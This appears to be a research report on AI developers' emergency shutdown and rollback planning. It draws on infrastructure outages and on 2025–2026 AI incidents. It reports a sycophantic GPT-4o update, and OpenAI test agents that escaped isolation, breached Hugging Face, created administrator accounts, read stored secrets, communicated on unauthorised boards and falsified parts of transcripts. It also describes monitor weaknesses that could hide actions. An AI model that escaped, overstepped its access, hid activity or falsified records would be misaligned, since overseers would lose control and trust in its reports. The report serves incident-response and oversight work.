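The rollback was quick once engineers knew what to restore. At 13:05 they moved two affected services to an earlier version of the traffic software, which had the same fault but did less damage. By 13:37 they had identified the oversized file as the trigger. At 14:24 they confirmed that an older copy worked, and by 14:30 it was in use worldwide.

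Most of the delay came from diagnosing the problem. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran entirely on another company's systems, went down at about the same time. Prince calls this a coincidence, but it led some engineers to wrongly suspect an attack on both Cloudflare and the page. The attack seemed more plausible because they knew the page was hosted independently.

### A shared account

The Australian pension fund UniSuper kept duplicate systems in two places within a single Google Cloud service. Capital Brief reports that the outage began on 3 May 2024 and that members were due to regain access to their accounts on 9 May. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said that the deletion of its private cloud subscription had removed both duplicates, and that backups with another provider had reduced data loss and greatly helped the recovery.

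Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes a narrower failure. Google staff left one field blank when they set up UniSuper's private cloud. Their internal tool treated the blank as a one-year term, and the system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because the system sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested. The rest of UniSuper's Google account survived, including backups in a separate Google storage service in the same region. Google credits those backups and another company's backup software with speeding up the recovery.

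The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) claims that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not had an outside backup. Google's description of the incident contradicts this. The second provider clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether UniSuper could have recovered without it. The stronger argument for a second provider is that nobody can know in advance how much of an account a mistake will affect. In a note added when it republished the article, The Pragmatic Engineer reports that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the whole account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. A backup in the same account would be of little use during such a block.

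### A shared site

A battery fire broke out on 26 September 2025 at the South Korean government's main data centre in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire took nearly 22 hours to put out and took 647 systems offline, including 436 public services. The fire damaged 96 of these systems. Operators shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*.

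The system lost permanently was G-Drive, which officials used to store their work files. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that G-Drive was the only one of the 96 damaged systems without a backup, and that 858 terabytes of data disappeared. According to the Interior Ministry, as quoted by a commenter on the online forum Hacker News, the centre backed up most systems daily, both to other equipment on site and to a remote site, but G-Drive's structure did not allow external backups.

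Backups saved the other systems' data but did not quickly restore their services. Officials arranged to move the 96 systems to a cloud at another government centre in Daegu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire': 25.2% of Paralyzed Administrative Systems Restored*. Even systems the fire had not touched needed power, cooling and network equipment before they could restart. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that about 450 services were running again by 23 October, nearly four weeks after the fire.

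The government also lacked a complete list of what it had lost. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire* reports that the count of affected systems rose from 647 to 709 on 9 October, after engineers restored the software that managed the data centre. So officials had been setting priorities for almost two weeks from a list that was missing 62 systems, although a printed inventory would have cost almost nothing.

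### Untested copies

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and manage code. On 31 January 2017 its main database stopped copying changes to the standby server, and engineers tried to rebuild the standby. Their copying program appeared to hang because it was waiting silently for the main server. This was normal, but GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the company's runbooks did not explain it clearly. An engineer meant to clear what seemed to be leftover files from the standby, but started deleting the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two later, after about 300 gigabytes had been deleted.

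GitLab had four ways of copying data, but none of them gave it a quick recovery:

- The standby server was already empty, because engineers had wiped it in order to rebuild it.
- A program exported the database to Amazon storage every day, or so the company believed. GitLab was running the wrong version of the program, which stopped with an error each time. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
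- Microsoft's cloud service could take snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had not switched this on for its database servers because it assumed the other methods were sufficient.
- A daily snapshot supplied data to a test system. This one worked, although GitLab had not designed it for disaster recovery, and the latest scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old.

By luck, an engineer had made an extra snapshot about six hours before the deletion, and the team restored the database from it. The transfer took around 18 hours, about as long as the whole outage, because the test system's disks were cheap and slow. The company permanently lost six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

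GitLab says the testing was not done because nobody was responsible for it. An offline duplicate of the daily export would have contained no data, because the export itself had none. The company could still communicate because the tools it used did not depend on the broken website. Engineers asked for help on Slack, kept notes in a Google document and published announcements from a separate private copy of GitLab's software.

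### An offline duplicate or a separate organisation

A better internal copy would have helped in most of these cases, and only the UniSuper case gives much support to keeping a copy with a separate organisation. The table's last two columns are judgements about what would have shortened the outage or reduced the loss.

| Outage | What recovery shared with the service | Internal offline duplicate | Separate organisation |
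|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, about 5½ hours | Network | Some help, as printed procedures; engineers still needed access to the buildings | Not needed to hold a copy; an independent network connection might have helped |
| Maersk, nine days to restore logins | Login system | Large benefit | Not needed to hold a copy; outside staff and networks helped |
| Cloudflare, about three hours | Login system | Benefit for customers with a stored token and staff with working emergency logins | Not needed |
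| UniSuper, about six days before members were due to log in | Cloud subscription | Probably enough, if kept on UniSuper's own machines | Helped in practice |
| South Korea, over a third of systems still down after nearly four weeks | Building | Would have saved G-Drive if kept at another site | Not needed |
| GitLab, about 18 hours | Nothing in particular; the main backups had failed or did not exist | No benefit without testing | No benefit without testing |

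Maersk's case is the clearest argument for keeping an offline duplicate, because its server in Lagos was offline by accident. Powell said at a conference in 2019 that companies need offline backups and a routine for checking that they work, according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

Outside firms still helped Maersk recover. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra workers. When Maersk could not buy enough USB sticks to send clean software to its offices, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the software over their networks to their own local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. An AI developer might gain more from an agreement with such a firm for emergency staff and network access than from paying it to store a sealed envelope.

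All six operators were trying to restore service, and their interests mostly coincided with their customers'. None wanted to keep a dangerous system running, so the cases provide no evidence about the most distinctive argument for outside custody, that a developer's management might refuse to carry out its own plan. None of the companies disappeared, so the cases don't test the argument from bankruptcy either.

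### How much weight the cases can bear

All six outages are famous, and a failure is more likely to become famous if it also disables the tools for repairing it. Operators rarely publish a report when they restore a backup in ten minutes. Without knowing how many recoveries went smoothly, nobody can use these cases to estimate how often copies fail together or the shared part of the risk in the common-cause calculation. The same incidents also include successes, such as the 95 damaged South Korean systems that had backups.

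The operators wrote or supplied most of the accounts, and they had reputations to protect. Google Cloud says the UniSuper deletion was "not a systemic issue", which outsiders cannot easily check. Powell described events at Maersk that happened before he joined. But GitLab and Cloudflare published embarrassing details they could have left out, and measurements by Martinho and Strickx support Facebook's account of how its systems disappeared from the internet.

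Most of the losses also involved data, tools or access rather than written instructions. No operator reports that its engineers had the right access but could not find the emergency plan. The nearest examples are the gap in GitLab's runbooks, Maersk's lack of a plan for a total loss and the incomplete South Korean inventory. At GitLab and Maersk, the necessary text did not exist, so more copies would not have helped.

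### When responders switch off their own tools

An AI developer may keep its runbooks on an internal website and its credentials in an online password manager, and its emergency team may meet in a chat service that uses the company's login. A shutdown could make all of these unavailable. Facebook's engineers lost their tools by accident, but an AI developer dealing with escaped agents might deliberately cut the network its own tools depend on. At Maersk, Banks cut the network deliberately, and by 11 o'clock that morning everyone was leaving the office, where the barriers and gates no longer worked.

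The order of the steps therefore affects whether the responders can finish them. Suppose the runbook tells an operator to revoke the agents' credentials, cut the network, fetch the known-good version and start it. If agents and staff use the same login system, a broad revocation may lock out the operator. Cutting the network may then remove access to the chat and the rest of the runbook. The known-good weights may be in storage the operator can no longer reach. A developer can find such problems on paper by listing what each step needs and crossing out whatever an earlier step has switched off.

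An offline copy of the instructions is easy to make, and Facebook's experience suggests adding directions for entering the data centre. A group on an outside messaging service can replace the company's chat if its members join in advance from personal accounts. Credentials are harder to duplicate safely. The NotPetya malware spread through Maersk partly because it stole the login of an administrator with wide powers who had used an infected machine the day before. Banks guesses that if Maersk had granted such powers only for limited periods, the attack would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. A permanently active emergency account on an ordinary laptop would recreate that weakness. Offline storage and short-lived access reduce it but take longer to use.

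Developers that guard their weights closely against theft face the trade-off that Facebook described. Each extra lock helps protect the model but also delays engineers who need to reach the machines in person. A developer can shorten that delay and keep most of the protection by deciding beforehand who may enter and giving the data centre's guards an offline list of those people.

The old version's weights also have to be stored where they can be loaded quickly. At about 60 megabits per second, the speed that GitLab reported for its slow disks, copying one terabyte would take about 37 hours. A developer that wants to roll back within an hour has to keep the old version near machines that can run it, and keep enough of those machines free. But if the old and current versions are in one building or one cloud account, a fire or a mistaken deletion could destroy both. The practical answer is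 probably to keep one copy of the old version near the serving machines for ordinary rollbacks and another elsewhere for disasters. If a cloud provider offers to suspend the developer's whole account in an emergency, the developer has to consider that the suspension could also block access to the old version and the logs.

Some of AI developers' dependencies have no close equivalent at Maersk or UniSuper. Cloudflare describes its own problem as "Cloudflare runs on Cloudflare", and many AI developers likewise use their own models to write code, search documents and investigate faults. Cloudflare now uses AI systems to check all its code changes against its engineering rules. If an AI developer required its own model's approval for code changes, shutting down the model would also stop the developer from releasing the repair. The emergency plan would need to let named people approve a change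 without the model, and they would have to be able to read the code themselves.

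## AI systems halted or rolled back in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of four occasions in 2025 and 2026 when they stopped an AI system or returned to an earlier one. Neither company reports losing its network, login system or instructions in these cases, whereas staff at Facebook and Maersk knew quickly that something was wrong but had lost the means to repair it. Most of the delay in the AI cases came from noticing the fault and deciding to act, and a second copy of the plan does little to speed up either step.

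### A routine rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

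Users had the faulty version for about four days, and the rollback took one of them. That is slow compared with Cloudflare, which had its older file in use worldwide six minutes after confirming that it worked, though a model is much larger than a settings file and needs special machines to run it. OpenAI might have gone faster in a real emergency. It does not mention a recovery time objective, the longest time that a plan allows between a failure and the return of the function. If a day is normal for a service of this size, a plan for a dangerous fault also needs something quicker than a full rollback, such as changing the prompt or closing the model to new requests.

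Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard test results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, which made it harder for users to connect odd behaviour with a new version.

OpenAI lists six improvements to testing, approval and communication, none of which would make the next rollback faster. It does not mention a written rollback plan, although the earlier version was evidently ready to use. OpenAI needed nothing from outside the company except users' complaints. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the previous version did not have the fault to the same degree and the company wanted to go back to it.

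### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The order used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

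The Free Press Journal reports that the order took effect immediately. That left no time to build a system for identifying foreign nationals, and an ordinary customer account is unlikely to record the citizenship of everyone who uses it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

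The letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards in Fable. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said that it revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's description of it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

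This is the closest public case to a dispute between a developer and a government over a shutdown. It does not test the argument that management might refuse, because Anthropic objected but complied, and nobody needed another copy of its shutdown procedure. A copy might still have helped the officials who drafted the order. If Anthropic had stated in a filed plan that it could not separate users by nationality, they would have known that an order aimed at foreigners would also cut off Americans, though they may have known this already and accepted it.

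Anthropic said it was recalling a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. It had no warning itself, so it could not warn any of them beforehand. A contact list would have helped only afterwards, to tell safety-critical customers which older model to use. Older Claude models were still running, but a product built on Fable may not work properly with one of them. Anthropic does not say how many customers switched or what stopped working.

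*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the government first let a group of US organisations use Mythos again under a separate approval. The Department of Commerce then lifted the controls, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The interruption lasted 19 days based on the dates, though it is described as three weeks in that article and as two in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

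Mythos returned early to approved organisations, which suggests that Anthropic could separate a defined group of customers once it had time. A list of essential users, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' fictional emergency, might therefore have shortened the interruption for some of those users. The government would have had to accept the list, and each organisation would have had to vouch for its staff.

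The ban on foreign employees also affects the response team. Such an order may bar an engineer who knows how to repair or restore a model from working on it. A developer with an international staff would need deputies whom a nationality rule does not exclude.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives an unusually detailed record of what the company noticed and when:

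- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet.
- 27 June: a security alert leads responders to the agents' activity. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
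- 7 July: hacking tests resume, with the service rebuilt.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 19 July: another alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part publicly.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an attack by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

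On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the cause within a day of comparing it. An agreed channel for sharing such evidence would probably have helped more than sharing emergency plans.

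Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. Some information was not passed on. One team had seen activity on the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. On 27 June, responders found the right test and could have stopped it, but chose not to. Duplicate copies of the plan would not have changed that decision, but a plan that listed unauthorised communication between agents as a reason to stop a test might have.

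The restart on 7 July also went wrong. Gruetzemacher's framework requires responders to eliminate a threat before lifting containment. OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had misused but had not dealt with their tendency to look for ways out, and the agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI knew about it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why. OpenAI's responders first stopped the hacking tests a week later.

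The first attempt to stop the tests came about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not say whether any emergency credentials were among them. Agents with this level of access can read emergency passwords kept in an ordinary online secrets store, which is a good reason to keep those passwords offline.

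The halt also involved more than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported having shut down every job involving the models in that family. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model responsible and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A current list of every place where a model runs would have shortened this search.

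OpenAI says that its customers lost no service, because the main model was an internal prototype, but its research was interrupted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in any use of its most advanced models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the investigation alone used $4 million to $15 million of computing, though the total cost is unknown.

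Most of these times come from OpenAI itself. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

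METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, replacing the commands they had run with different ones. Although the falsification was small in scale, it supports the NCSC's advice to keep records that nobody can change, and suggests storing them where the agents cannot write to them. An outside custodian could help keep these records more easily than it could help with the shutdown itself.

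### OpenAI's revised response procedure

The Hugging Face case is the only one of the four in which the developer names a written plan. OpenAI had an "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" before the incident. It is now adding a procedure for agents that circumvent restrictions or coordinate without permission, which sets severity levels and a response for each. The procedure will also specify which teams take part and who may pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These additions suggest that the earlier plan was unclear on these points.

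In the new process, software monitors the models' reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

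This reverses the choice staff made in June. They had found that the agents' activity was real, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is false. OpenAI says responders are "expected" to pause, but does not explain what happens if they decide against it.

If the rule had been applied to the alert on 19 July and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders did not immediately know which test had caused the alert, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop all work of a particular type, which would let responders act before they find the exact source. These tools would also stop more harmless work.

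OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

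OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The case for this is strong in research, because agents can act much faster than a team can meet. A false alarm there would interrupt an experiment that engineers could restart, but in a public service it might cut off a hospital. OpenAI does not say whether it intends to extend autonomous shutdown to public services.

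An automatic stop also needs a backup that does not rely on the same monitors. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

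### The pause after 20 September

OpenAI published the 30-minute rule on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Staff were then unsure whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

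That is five times the 30 minutes in the rule, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether this alert was severe enough for the rule to apply. Staff may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it had not stopped automatically. A runbook can prevent this confusion with an instruction to stop the run manually whenever the automatic stop fails, and to investigate afterwards.

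The agent did little apparent harm, but OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had failed, which also cast doubt on the safety of the other runs that depended on it.

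The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. It came soon after news that the company's agents had overstepped their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, The Straits Times reports. Before restarting, it cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. This restart had a clearer condition than the one on 7 July, because OpenAI had said in advance that it would first confirm the repair and test the system further, though it ran those tests itself.

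### What people outside the developers held

Outsiders had useful evidence in several of these cases. ChatGPT users noticed its flattery, and Hugging Face had records of an attack that OpenAI had not yet recognised as its own. The US government wanted Fable suspended but shared little of its evidence with the company that had to act.

Incidents can also involve organisations that test models for developers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The institute controlled its own access when it halted its tests. An outside tester with that control can stop the copy it is using without waiting for the developer, but it cannot stop the developer's other copies.

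Many affected organisations may have no evidence of an incident until the developer contacts them. OpenAI's review of its models' activity since July led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, The Straits Times reports. An emergency plan could not have listed all of them beforehand, but it can specify who searches the logs for affected organisations, who contacts them and how soon. Those organisations also need a contact at the developer whom they can call at any hour if they notice an incident first.

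According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A log kept outside the company would also preserve a record of what the company knew at each point. Dubach notes that OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face incident as it learned more, which he considers reasonable as long as each correction is dated and explained.

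None of these outsiders is known to have held a copy of a developer's emergency plan. The cases support sharing evidence better and clarifying who has the authority to stop a system, but they do not show whether it helps for an outsider to hold the plan. In the table, "not public" means published accounts of the case do not give the answer.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | OpenAI training run, September 2026 |
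|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Some expert testers, then users | US government | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the intrusion | OpenAI, through an alert |
| Who stopped it | OpenAI | Anthropic, under a government order | OpenAI stopped the tests; Hugging Face responded on its own systems | OpenAI, by hand |
| Time taken | About 24 hours for the rollback | Announced the same day; exact time not public | About 5½ hours from the July alert to the first stops; ten days to the last reported shutdown | About 2½ hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert; time before that not public |
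| Earlier version ready | Yes | Older models available; how well they replaced Fable not public | Not needed for an internal prototype | Not public; OpenAI abandoned the run |
| Written plan mentioned | No; whether one existed not public | No; whether one existed not public | Yes; where OpenAI keeps it not public | Use of the response plan not public |
| Useful material held outside | User complaints | Government's authority and evidence | Hugging Face's records of the attack | Not public |
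| Copy of the plan held outside | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

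## What developers disclose about their plans

It is unclear from published accounts of those four cases where the developer kept its plan and whether anyone outside had a copy. The answer may be in the policies that AI companies publish about dangerous models, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined them later, so at least eight had not published one by the end of 2025. The European Union and California have since included frameworks in their rules for large developers.

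Developers mostly build frameworks around capability thresholds. For instance, a developer promises to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An emergency plan overlaps with a framework, but it starts from an event, such as an alert, and tells staff how to respond. A company can therefore have a detailed framework that doesn't tell the person on call what to do in an emergency.

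### Commitments in the twelve frameworks

The most detailed review of these documents comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, along with the supporting passages and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

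The scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The reviewers therefore also calculated the score of a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who takes decisions and who checks them. There, a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Governance should be the easiest part to improve, because a company can appoint a deputy or name a decision-maker without new research.

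Most of the twelve companies' documents used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An engineer could not tell from such a document whether they were allowed to stop a model. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later. For loss of control, where a shutdown plan matters most, most of them described open research questions.

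The study uses "containment measures" narrowly, to mean information security that keeps thieves from taking a model's weights and keeps the model from copying itself outside the company's systems. A company could do well on those criteria without having any instructions for shutting a model down.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' frameworks do not share a consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Such a threshold was the part of a plan that OpenAI's staff most needed on 27 June 2026, when they had found the right test and let it continue. OpenAI later adopted one, which gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, but it applies only to that company. RAND also warns that containment may fail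 if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A vague trigger is therefore more harmful than a vague procedure, since staff can improvise a procedure but cannot recover the hours lost before the response begins.

### Emergency plans in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) concluded that none of the companies had shown convincingly how it would prevent catastrophic misuse of its models or a loss of control over them. The highest grade in "existential safety", the part of the index that covers such plans, was a D for the second edition in a row.

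The Future of Life Institute based that grade on a company-by-company search for a "control plan", meaning measures that would keep an AI system under control even if it worked against its operators. It searched public documents and companies' survey answers.

| Company | Document quoted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | No public control plan; a promise to write a safety argument once AI can replace junior researchers |
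| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 2025 | No public control plan; four example safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0, both 2025 | Early sketch of a plan, without technical details |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None | No public control plan |
| Z.ai | Survey answer | Emergency measures reported; no formal or public plan disclosed |

The passages from the three American frameworks mostly cover detecting problems. OpenAI's example safeguards are an AI monitor that watches agents, human approval of their actions, reasoning that people can read, and a log that nobody can edit. Google DeepMind proposes to automatically monitor a model's written reasoning once the model can undermine human control. It expects to need additional measures if a model can reason in ways that monitors cannot follow, and says these require research. Anthropic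 commits to identifying the most immediate risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it has reduced them, but only once AI can fully automate the work of junior AI researchers.

All of this would help an emergency team. A record like OpenAI's uneditable log, for example, would have exposed the agents that falsified their transcripts in July 2026. But the quoted passages contain no instructions for what to do after the monitor raises an alarm. They also don't mention a drill, an earlier version kept ready for a rollback, a copy of the plan held outside the company, or an outsider who could activate it. Other parts of the same documents may cover some of these points, and developers may have revised their frameworks since the passages were published in 2025.

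Z.ai, a Chinese developer, disclosed much more about emergencies than the others. It told the institute that it had:

- a documented emergency response plan for AI safety incidents, with trigger thresholds, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week;
- at least one full live drill or simulation in the previous 12 months;
- the ability to return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours;
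- the ability to tighten a model's safeguards quickly, or remove a particular capability such as web browsing, everywhere at once.

This is close to the minimum a usable plan needs to contain. It comes from a company that is not on METR's list of twelve, so a search limited to published frameworks would have missed it. The 12-hour figure is a useful commitment because someone could test it. It is half the time OpenAI actually took to roll back GPT-4o, though Z.ai was describing what it could do.

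Z.ai's answer warrants caution because the company assessed itself and, as the institute notes, has not disclosed the plan. The summary of its answer does not describe what the drill rehearsed or what went wrong. Z.ai also releases the weights of many of its models, so a worldwide rollback would miss the copies that other people run. RAND notes that other people can use and modify open models without anyone monitoring what happens, so the developer may not learn of an emergency.

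The Future of Life Institute published a newer edition of its index in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, the earlier eight and the French developer Mistral, in six areas of safety practice. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. These rankings are a poor guide to emergency planning because they combine everything the index measures, so a company can rise by publishing more test results without changing its shutdown plan.

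### Scores for containment plans

In an August 2026 assessment, Guidelight AI Standards used public evidence to rate Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from 0 to 5 on six practices, including having plans for containing an AI system. According to secondary reports, containment plans had the lowest average score of the six, at 1.2. OpenAI scored 3, Google 2 and xAI 1, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0.

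With only five companies, the average is less informative than the individual scores. If one company published a good plan and moved from 0 to 5, the average would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 even if the other four changed nothing.

Anthropic's score is the clearest evidence that even a careful overall ranking can't replace a score on emergency plans, because the company ranked highest of the twelve in SaferAI's study. The two results are compatible because SaferAI assessed each company's risk management as a whole. A developer can define its thresholds and responsibilities better than its rivals while publishing nothing about how it would contain a model.

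OpenAI's position also differs between reviews. The Future of Life Institute found no public control plan at OpenAI in 2025 and an early sketch at Google DeepMind, but Guidelight put OpenAI ahead of Google. The reviewers may have been looking for different things. By the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face incident had also led OpenAI to publish a good deal about how it responds to emergencies. If that explains part of the score, OpenAI got credit for disclosures that followed a serious failure. Companies that had no such failure, or did not report one, had less reason to publish this kind of information.

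### What a zero means

A reviewer who relies on public evidence gives a company zero whether it has no plan or keeps a good plan private. How worrying that score is depends on how often companies with plans publish them.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers have a workable plan and that those without one always score zero. If only one in five developers with a plan publishes evidence of it, a score of zero lowers the chance that a particular company has a plan from 50% to about 44%. If nine in ten publish such evidence, a zero lowers the chance to about 9%.

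The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers are closer to the first situation. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore in April 2025 and a written response plan before the Hugging Face incident, whether or not it had promised either in a public document. Anthropic, which scored zero for containment, evidently knew how to withdraw Fable and Mythos at short notice. However, withdrawing a model is easier than containing an agent that has escaped, so the suspension doesn't show that Anthropic has a plan for containment.

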